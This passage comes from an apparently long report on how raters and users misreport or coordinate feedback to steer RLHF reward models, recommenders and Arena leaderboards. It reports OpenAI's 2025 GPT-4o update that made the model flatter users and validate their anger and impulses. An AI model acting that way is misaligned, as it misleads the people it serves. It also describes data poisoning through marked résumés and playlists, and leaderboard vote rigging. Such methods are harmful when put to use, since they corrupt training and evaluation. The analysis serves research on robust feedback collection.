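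The researchers had already selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't mean that 57% of all ratings lack a preference behind them. The classification also depends heavily on content. An inconsistent score for a greeting counts as having no preference because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. But it is also boring, and a rater who had stopped paying attention would produce the same scores.

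Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently. This rules out people who never pay attention, but not those who pay attention when something looks like a check, as in the gold-question example, and skim the rest. Their four categories don't include gaming, although they acknowledge the list isn't exhaustive.

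In one study, less consistent raters also tended to judge content less harmful. Raters below the median for inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than those above it. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This is strong evidence that inconsistency isn't just noise that cancels out, but weaker evidence that the new verdicts are right. Part of the pattern could come from the scale itself. A rater who finds nearly everything extremely harmful gives scores of 95 and 100, which leave no room to be inconsistent by 15 points, while a rater who sees degrees of harm might give the same item 50 one day and 70 the next. Someone who clicks 100 every time without reading is perfectly consistent, so removing the inconsistent raters would keep him and remove the more thoughtful rater. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open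 whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A single rating can't show whether the rater was careless, had no opinion or was gaming the system. The company could help distinguish these explanations by changing the conditions, since each predicts a different result.

| Test | Carelessness | No settled opinion | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair weeks later | Answers vary even on easy pairs | Answers vary mostly on close or trivial pairs | Answers stay the same while the reward does |
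| Hide an easy pair that doesn't look like a check | Often wrong | Usually right | Worse than on obvious checks |
| Pay for more reading time | Answers become more consistent | Little change | Improves if raters were skimming to save time |
| Offer "no real preference" as an answer | Chosen if it is quicker | Chosen often on close pairs | Chosen if it doesn't hurt the score |
| Randomly change what earns a bonus | No change in a particular direction | No change in a particular direction | Answers move towards the bonus |

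The most useful test for detecting gaming is to vary how raters are paid. Suppose a company randomly assigns half its raters to a flat hourly wage and the other half to a bonus for agreeing with other raters. If 60% of the flat-wage group and 80% of the bonus group choose response B, the difference can't come from their opinions, which should be the same on average. The bonus might have made raters think harder, so the company should also ask both groups what they expect their colleagues to choose. If the bonus increases choices of B mainly among raters who expect their colleagues to choose it, those raters are probably guessing the majority.

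Some problems will get past several of these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both will answer consistently, and the company will discover the difference only if it asks them what they meant. Instructions can also change raters' opinions. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters who had first checked answers for a list of specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. They may have sincerely come to care more about what they had been told to look for.

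One rater can also do all of these things in an afternoon. She might skim an essay because she has only five minutes, score a greeting at random because she doesn't care about greetings, and choose the longer of two recipes because she thinks her colleagues will. More time would help with the essay, the company would lose nothing by leaving out the greeting, and she would give her real opinion of the recipes only if the bonus were different. If the company removed its most inconsistent raters, it might remove her for scoring the greeting at random and keep a colleague who always picks the longer answer.

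## Can a rater steer the trained model by misreporting preferences?

Three raters want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 4 and 9 paragraphs long, respectively. If the company trains the model to produce the average length they report, and all three report honestly, answers will be 5 paragraphs long. The third rater can get the length she wants by exaggerating. If she reports 21, the average becomes (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9.

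If the company uses the median, the middle of the three reports, answers will be 4 paragraphs long. Whether the third rater reports 21 or 2,100, the median is still 4. She can change it only by reporting less than 4, which makes the answers shorter when she wants them longer. Similarly, the first rater can only make the answers longer when he wants them shorter, and the second already has the length he wants. A rule for combining reports is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here, unlike the average.

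The third rater cares how the model turns out, unlike a rater who copies her colleagues to earn a bonus. Whether the third rater can steer a real model depends on how RLHF combines raters' choices.

### How ordinary RLHF averages

Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, so nobody can report a number such as 21. But the company pools their choices, and the reward model learns from the share of raters who chose each answer, which is an average of their votes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled choices benefits each person as much, on average, as one that handles every request by picking a rater at random and following her choice. The proof assumes that people value answers by adding up known features, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in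 use as in training.

This leaves some room to exaggerate. Suppose one of 100 raters slightly prefers warm answers to terse ones and, because the choice is close, picks the warm answer 60% of the time. If she picks it every time, the model's share of warm answers rises by 0.4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the rater when raters' choices are noisy. It is a mild form of misreporting, since she still favors the answer she prefers, only more consistently. A rater who already picks her preferred answer every time cannot exaggerate further, and they prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if all raters do this.

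### Lying about an answer nobody wants

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule under which people can gain by lying. With $m$ possible answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

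which is the average probability that a rater prefers $a$ to another answer. (The sum includes $a$ itself, which counts as one half.) The theorem says that the reward model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two other raters rank them B, A, C. An answer gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer, which gives the same ranking as the formula.

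| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| B's two supporters claim to prefer C to A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A's three supporters also claim to prefer C to B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

In the second row, B's supporters lie only when they compare A with C, so a company that checks the direct comparison of A with B still finds that 60% of raters chose A. Yet the fitted scores put B about 0.3 ahead. A's supporters can win again by retaliating, but the reward model then ranks C, which everybody thinks is worst, above B.

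The lie can backfire on raters who misjudge their colleagues' preferences. Suppose two of the other three raters prefer A, then C, then B, and the third prefers C, then A, then B. A would still win if everyone reported honestly. But if B's supporters tell the same lie as before, they get the answer they like least, because C wins with 6 points to A's 5 and B's 4.

These raters are perfectly consistent, but the reassuring result doesn't protect the company because it assumes the model uses the scores differently. If the model always gives the top-scoring answer, C never appears in the second row, so B's supporters lose nothing by pretending to like it. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead consider a model that chooses between pairs of answers with the fitted probabilities, so the lie would sometimes make it give C instead of A. Suppose B's supporters value B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0. Their lie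 raises what they get from 1 to 2 if the model always gives the top answer, but lowers their average from 1.47 to 1.33 if it chooses between random pairs. Real RLHF is somewhere in between, because of the penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A real reward model also can't give every answer an arbitrary score, so the Borda count is only a rough guide. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes earlier proofs that a reward model that adds up features can score $b$ above $a$ even when every rater prefers $a$, which never happens under the Borda count. A rater who planned her lies around the Borda count might therefore get a different result from the one she expected.

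Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, to show where raters disagree. They tested it on a mixture of two datasets, one rated for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixture, compared with at least 77% on either dataset alone. The method can therefore detect disagreement, but it can't distinguish a sincere minority from a dishonest one.

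### What one dishonest rater can do

A company could learn what each rater wants by keeping raters' choices separate instead of pooling them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether raters can manipulate such a system. In the paper, each rater values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using her own weights. She gets a fixed set of comparisons, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A dishonest rater picks false weights and answers as if they were hers. The company estimates each rater's weights and looks for the model with the highest average value to the raters.

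One example from Kleine Buening and colleagues has two raters and two answers that differ on two features, which could be detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, so A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. The researchers show that the same misreport works against a method that protects whichever rater is worst off, because she can pretend that A is worth nothing to her.

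The damage can be much greater. If $W$ is the average value to raters, $\hat\pi$ the model the company ends up with and $\pi^*$ the best one available, they prove that a single dishonest rater can push

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}$$

as close to zero as you like in the worst case. Suppose 100 honest raters each get just under 0.01 from answer A, for a total just under 1, and nothing from B. The dishonest rater gets 0.001 from B and nothing from A. She pretends to adore rhyme, which only B has and nobody really cares about, and claims that B is worth 1 to her, the most the method allows. The company chooses B, and 99.9% of the value disappears so that one person can gain 0.001.

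This works only because the others care so little that one rater's reported preference can outweigh all of theirs combined. If each honest rater got 0.5 from A, her report of 1 would be up against a total of 50. The two methods that the paper shows can be manipulated are research proposals for handling disagreement among raters. In ordinary pooled RLHF, a rater has only her own votes, so she can't claim that an answer is worth 100 times as much to her as to anyone else.

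### The cost of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method can be very wasteful. With $k$ raters, in the worst case,

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

so if the best model is worth 1, the method loses at least $(k-1)/k$. With ten raters, it may achieve only a tenth of the possible value.

The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that if an election has three or more possible winners and chance plays no part, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourite answers, each worth 1 to the rater who likes it and almost nothing to the others. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 to every rater, or 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one rater picks her favourite, which is worth about 1 in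 total. Choosing the rater at random is fairer, but the total is still about 1 whichever rater is drawn.

In practice, disagreements between raters may cause less trouble than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets of people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 people). They calculated the effect of letting a randomly drawn person's preferences decide each case, which is a strategyproof rule. It lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable value. They took the recorded choices as given, so the calculation shows how much value might be lost by preventing misreporting, but not whether anyone would misreport.

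The loss is largest when a few people care strongly about something that the majority mildly opposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly well-off customers. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but poorer students badly need to know about it. A rule that counts which answer people prefer, but not how strongly, will leave the grant out. The poorer students would have a good reason to exaggerate, and customers might be better off on average if they succeeded.

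### Taking the median of each feature

To limit lying without wasting so much, Kleine Buening and colleagues return to the median. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices.)

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
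3. Judge each possible model by the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the model that does best.

The method needs the features to be independently adjustable, so that the company can make answers warmer without making them less detailed. Each feature then has its own vote. If the company knew the reported weights exactly, a rater who likes warmth could only hurt herself by pretending otherwise, just as the rater who wanted 9 paragraphs could only make answers shorter. Errors in the estimates create some opportunity to lie, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is limited:

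$$\text{gain from lying} \le c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if rater $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves the limit.

If everyone is honest, the chosen model also falls short of the best one by at most

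$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The same limit holds if raters exaggerate in their own interest, because they would only overstate how much they like or dislike a feature, which does no harm here.

Hiring more raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second from growing, a company with ten times as many raters would need about 100 times as many comparisons from each. The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which happens if opinions are spread symmetrically. But if 1,000 raters prefer 2 paragraphs, 1,000 prefer 4 and 1,000 prefer 9, the median is still 4 and the average still 5.

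The assumption about independent features is the biggest weakness. In the example with detail and warmth, the model could become more detailed only by giving up warmth, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. Chatbot answers involve many such trade-offs. For example, a more complete answer usually takes longer to read. The paper's original version proves these results but reports no experiments.

### Charging for influence

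Another approach is to make lying expensive. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss that her report causes to others. Suppose A is worth $3 more than B to one rater and $2 more to another, while a third would pay $4 to have B instead. A wins by $5 to $4. If the third rater claims that B is worth $6 more to her, B wins, but she has to pay the $5 that the others lost, which is $1 more than she gains from having B.

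*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such charges when fine-tuning models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts them to people who only say which option they prefer, though it deals with allocating resources, not with chatbots. A company would find it hard to charge its own raters, who came to earn money and may not know how many dollars a warmer chatbot is worth to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

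A company that uses the same raters repeatedly could instead adjust how much weight it gives each one. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for weights that give a rater more influence or pay in the long run if she is honest. An earlier scheme by Hao and Duan gradually identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights accordingly. This approach works better for questions with correct answers than for matters of taste or politics, where a company can't easily tell an inaccurate rater from one who disagrees.

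### Do people try to steer an AI?

The closest experiments with people use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) told some players that their responses would train an AI. One experiment had 213 participants, according to the Washington University in St. Louis article *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*. Players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, which cost them money. In a second experiment, they rejected more unfair offers even when they would never encounter the AI.

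So some people will pay to influence a model, even when they have nothing to gain from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. Their motive is uncertain, because Kool told the university that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers and "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." In *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have maximised their present and future rewards, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

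Rejecting an offer in order to teach an AI fairness isn't quite misreporting either. A player who would normally accept $2 out of $10, but turns it down because an AI is learning, misrepresents what she would accept, though she may be showing honestly how she thinks the AI should behave. Researchers could test for strategic misreporting directly by randomly assigning raters to have their reports combined by either an average or a median, explaining the rule to them, and rewarding them according to how the model turned out. If raters exaggerate strategically, reports should be more extreme in the group whose reports are averaged.

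### Where manipulation is realistic

Most paid raters would find it hard to steer a model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but few are likely to understand it, since companies often don't even make clear the rules for staying in good standing. A single rater among hundreds or thousands also has very little influence, and has much more to gain from skimming than from misreporting preferences.

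Companies also select raters who will do as they ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A determined rater could give the expected answers during selection and later lie only about the few subjects she cares about, but someone who lied constantly would probably not be selected.

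The theory fits small expert panels better. Suppose five doctors score a proposed rule for medical answers from 0 to 10, and the company adopts it if the average is at least 5.5. Their honest scores are 3, 5, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5.4. If the doctor who most favors the rule reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5.8 and the rule passes. The median is 5 either way. Panel members may also know each other's views and how the company will combine their scores, which most raters don't.

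On politically contested questions, a few raters can change the result even in a large workforce if raters choose their own tasks. Suppose ten of 1,000 raters are activists who can see that a balanced answer about an election is more accurate, but choose the one that flatters their party. If everyone rates the question and 60% of the others prefer the balanced answer, it wins with about 59% of the vote. But if raters can choose their tasks, perhaps only 40 take this one, including all ten activists. If 60% of the other 30 prefer the balanced answer, it gets 18 of 40 votes and loses, whereas it would have won with 28 if the activists had answered honestly.

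Public consultations on how a model should behave may attract people with strong views, and organised groups can coordinate their answers. Organisers should probably explain how they will combine responses if they want the public's trust, but this also shows participants how to exploit the rule. If the question is about a single number, such as how long the model's answers should be, organisers can announce that they will use the median, and no one can gain by lying alone. They have no equally simple protection when participants rank several long policies, because each policy combines many features that participants can't vote on separately.

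## Do users shape their clicks and ratings to influence what a system learns?

People who press "like" on a music app can expect more songs of that kind the same day, so they have more reason than most paid raters to think about what the system learns from their clicks. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether users choose their clicks with this in mind.

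### The music player

The researchers built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. They told half of the participants at the start that the player would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study was about what music people in general like.

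Everyone first listened for five minutes, using the player as they would use Spotify. Before a second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got neither message. But the player picked songs at random for everyone, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed.

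People who thought the app learned from likes pressed like or dislike for 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 among people who thought it learned from listening time. The group given no information fell in between, roughly three songs from each of the other averages. So people already seem to assume that music apps learn from likes, and they use the buttons less when they hear that something else matters.

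By itself, the promise of recommendations led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip three more within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to teach the player faster. Frequent users of music apps responded more strongly than people who rarely used them. The researchers report that their conclusions didn't change when they counted likes per song, which matters because people who skip quickly hear more songs and have more chances to press a button.

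Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people pressed like more after hearing that likes mattered, but it less easily explains why the promise of recommendations, which mentioned no button, had an effect. However, information about the algorithm changed behaviour about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among those who expected them. This is hard to explain as strategy, because people who expected no recommendations had nothing to gain. Perhaps they wanted to help the study, or were following a habit from Spotify.

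People who give more likes may still be reporting their tastes accurately. A listener who clicks "like" on twelve songs she enjoys, instead of six, gives a fuller record of her taste, which a music company would welcome. The experiment counted clicks but couldn't compare them with what people enjoyed. The evidence of false clicks comes from a survey afterwards. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with the same artist, or used private browsing to keep a search out of their record.

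About 47% of participants described trying to influence what their own apps learn from them. This figure is rough because the question suggested examples and the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Even sincere users can mislead a company that compares two music recommenders by counting likes. If the new one gets more likes, people may prefer its songs, but Cen and colleagues point out that they may instead like its songs less and be pressing the button more often to correct it.

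### Fans and freelancers who coordinate

A listener can change her own feed, but she needs other people to act with her to change what a model does for everyone else. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how many people that takes. They took almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and trained a language model to tag them with IT skills. They simulated a group of freelancers putting an inconspicuous mark in their résumés to teach the model to assign a chosen skill to any résumé with that mark.

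When group members could change both the text of their own résumés and the skills recorded for them, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for nearly perfect success. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter between about 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, the model listed the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

So few people are enough because the model can learn what the mark means only from résumés that contain it, and nearly all of those belong to the group. Suppose a share $\xi$ of ordinary résumés already has the mark, and the group wants to succeed with probability $S$. If members can change the recorded skills too, and the company fits its data as well as possible, it is enough for the group to make up a share

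$$\alpha = \frac{\xi}{1-S+\xi}$$

of all résumés, even in the worst case. For a 90% chance of success with a mark that one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains, that is 0.1%, or 30 of 30,000 résumés. If one in 100 contains it, the group may need 9%, or about 2,700, because other people's résumés have already taught the model what the mark means.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a tactic that music fans could use more easily. They took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. Simulated fans each added the same new song to one playlist. Some put it in a random position, and others put it right after the playlist's least popular song, where the model had little else to learn from. The table gives the share of other people's playlists for which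 the model then recommended the song, calculated from the study's averages.

| Playlists the fans control | Random position | After the least popular song |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 0.34% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.86% | 2.1% |

Fans who coordinated 200 playlists, or 0.02% of the total, got about 23 times their share of recommendations. With 2,000 playlists they got about 11 times their share, so the advantage shrinks as the group grows. The fans also need to know which songs are unpopular across the whole service. When the researchers estimated this from public streaming counts, a group with 1,000 playlists still got about half the effect.

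Each fan changes a playlist by only one song, and the recommendations for everyone else stay nearly as good as before. Members therefore lose almost nothing by taking part, and a company that monitors the overall quality of its recommendations might not notice. But a star with millions of fans could use the same method as an unknown singer, and so could one person with thousands of fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner ran all their experiments offline, and they saw no sign that real fans used such strategies when Spotify collected the playlists, between 2010 and 2017.

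Fans have tried cruder methods. Sigg and colleagues' catalogue includes a singer who asked fans to play a song repeatedly, add it to playlists and use several accounts to raise its Spotify ranking. It also includes fan-fiction writers who published irreverent stories to confuse the services that collect text for AI training. The catalogue doesn't show whether any model learned from the stories.

### Why a learned system is easier to steer

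The DoorDash drivers who turned down low-paying orders believed they faced a fixed rule, which Sigg and colleagues say gives a group "fewer levers to turn". The drivers could use the rule to raise the pay for one order at a time, and the effect ended when they stopped turning orders down. The freelancers in the résumé experiment could create a rule that no engineer had written. The model would then apply that rule to people outside the group until the company retrained the model on other data.

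A group also needs to know less to influence a system that learns from data. The DoorDash campaign depended on a guess about how the software set pay, while the fans needed only to know that a recommender copies patterns in its data. In both the résumé and playlist experiments, a group had less influence when the researchers stopped training early, so a company that fits its system more closely to the data may make that system easier to steer.

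The exact group sizes probably won't carry over to other systems. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, criticise earlier work for neglecting how the choice of learning algorithm affects a group's power. Real groups may also compete. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) examines cases where several groups act at once and the outcome depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree.

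Free-riding is another obstacle. In a simple calculation by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs each person $c$, members gain $S$, and outsiders get a share $\gamma$ of that gain without doing anything. Joining pays only if

$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the burden of joining is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the group's success reaches 0.2. Above that level everybody does, so the hard part is reaching it. This may be easier for fans than for drivers, because a fan who enjoys promoting her favourite singer hardly considers it a burden.

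### What happens to a thumbs-up

Chatbot users can also supply training data, often without thinking of it that way. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

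Its competitor Anthropic has a similar rule for its commercial products, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. It doesn't train on those customers' conversations by default, but it may if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. It then stores the entire conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's identity before using it.

Conversations can also include edited drafts and reworded questions. If a user pastes back a corrected letter, a company could treat the correction as the better answer. Neither company explains in these statements how it uses such edits or how much weight it gives to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who wants to steer the model therefore can't see what her click did, whereas a Spotify listener sees her next recommendations.

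These rules also affect which conversations a company gets. A person who has opted out contributes only the ones she cared enough to rate, which probably went unusually well or badly. Removing identities protects users' privacy, but if a company does this before checking for repeated ratings, it can't tell 100 annoyed users from one user who complained 100 times.

The résumé experiment offers some guidance on how much a few users could change, but a model that tags résumés is much simpler than a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot company receives 500,000 ratings a week, and 1,000 of them come from an organised group. That is 0.2% of the total, too little to change the model's general manner. But if the group rates only answers about one lawsuit, and those answers get just 1,500 ratings from other users, the group supplies 40% of the ratings on that subject. Whether the model's answers about the lawsuit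 would change depends on how much the company relies on user ratings and what else it has taught the model about the subject.

### Votes in public rankings

Arena (also known as LMArena, and formerly as Chatbot Arena) is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same method that reward models use. Companies care about their rank because a high one attracts customers and investors. Arena has also published more than 100,000 of its votes, so a developer could train a reward model on them.

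In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added simulated votes to these published votes, which cover 55 models. When strategic votes made up as much as about 10% of the total, some models rose 15 to 20 places. Many models rose two or three places when strategic votes made up less than 2%.

A vote between two models can help a third, just as raters could help answer B by pretending to like C. The equivalent voting rule is the Borda count, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documented strategic voting under it in real elections in Kiribati.

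Supporters can also help a model while voting honestly, by repeatedly asking about subjects on which it does well. In the simulations, this lifted models by up to 15 places. A search for insincere votes wouldn't detect it. Similarly, when a warehouse picker chooses light items, each entry in the record is true and only the mix is misleading.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran tests on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker needed roughly a thousand votes to alter a simulated ranking that had no bot protection. The researchers behind the second study worked with Arena's developers to add defences, which should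 make an attack much more expensive.

None of these researchers tried to manipulate the live ranking. Fleisig and colleagues expect the number of votes needed to grow roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking, and Arena's main text ranking has more than five million. At 2% of that total, raising a model two or three places would take about 100,000 votes. Min and colleagues' much lower figure suggests that a model just behind a close competitor could need far fewer.

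Closely ranked models can change places even if nobody is cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes swapped first and second place in one set of Arena data. The researchers searched for the two votes that mattered most, and both models were versions of GPT-4, so the result doesn't suggest that two votes could put a poor model on top. It is a good reason, though, to ignore tiny gaps between the leaders.

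Betting gives people outside the AI companies a motive to interfere. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market where people bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. Struct's *Will Zai have the best AI model at the end of February* shows $635,000 of trading on a similar question, though that total can count the same dollar many times.

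The closest real case Castle describes is a song that briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026, after bettors had given it about a 2.5% chance of doing so. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting market had already paid out. There is no public proof that a bettor bought the streams, and Castle, a security vendor, has an interest in making bots sound alarming. Still, the timing shows why removing false votes later may not deter someone who needs them to last only until a bet pays out.

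### When honest approval misleads

In April 2025 OpenAI discovered that users can distort what a model learns without trying to. On 24 April it began releasing an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. The update also included other changes, such as improvements to how ChatGPT used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

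Suppose somebody shows the chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The company multiplies the thumbs score by a weight and adds it to the main score.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

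Once the weight exceeds 0.8, training favours flattery. Everyone who pressed thumbs up enjoyed the answer, so the company has no dishonest ratings to remove, and collecting more ratings wouldn't help.

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness. Before the release, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so the flattery that training had rewarded could easily score well in them too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

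This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. It is good evidence that a flattering model can pass tests of user approval, but weaker evidence that the ratings made the model flattering.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if users in trials liked the model. OpenAI made these plans within a week of the failure, so they don't show how well the changes worked. Its current data policy still allows it to train on conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down. Giving long-term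 satisfaction more weight may not be enough, since some people may keep coming back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

### Users compared with drivers

In the music experiment, people both under and over 35 changed how they used the buttons, and the effect wasn't confined to a few enthusiasts. For personal feeds, this contradicts the prediction, suggested by the workplace evidence, that most users would barely adapt because they usually gain nothing from a click. The prediction still looks reasonable for chatbots, where users have less to gain and little chance to learn what works.

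| | Driver at Reagan National | Listener with a personal feed | Chatbot user training a general model | Bettor on a model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A higher fare tonight | Better songs | A slightly different model for everybody | A payout |
| Knowledge of the rule | Sees the surge within minutes | Sees the next recommendations | Can't see what a thumb changed | Can watch the ranking |
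| People needed | Most drivers in the car park | One | Many, but fewer on a rare subject | A group, or one person with many accounts |

Drivers at an airport can also see who has joined a log-off, while fans have to trust strangers to change their playlists. But a fan who doesn't take part does little harm to the others, whereas a driver who stays online may take the other drivers' passengers. A fan campaign is therefore easier to sustain, provided somebody organises it.

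Chatbot users may become more like listeners as chatbots adapt to each person. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was building ways for users to give real-time feedback that directly influences their own conversations. A user could then give a thumbs-down to a correct but long answer to get shorter ones in future. If the company also trained the general model on that click, it would penalize a correct answer.

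## Which ways of collecting feedback still work when people adapt to them?

Paying raters 50 cents a comparison rewards them for skimming. A flat wage of $15 an hour would remove that reward. A careful five-minute comparison would then cost the company $1.25 instead of 50 cents, but it could still be the cheaper way to buy accurate feedback.

If careful readers choose the better answer 90% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time and costs $3.75. If skimmers are right 65% of the time, the company needs about 37 of them to match that accuracy, which costs $18.50. Even this assumes that the skimmers don't all favour the longer answer.

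### Pay and motivation

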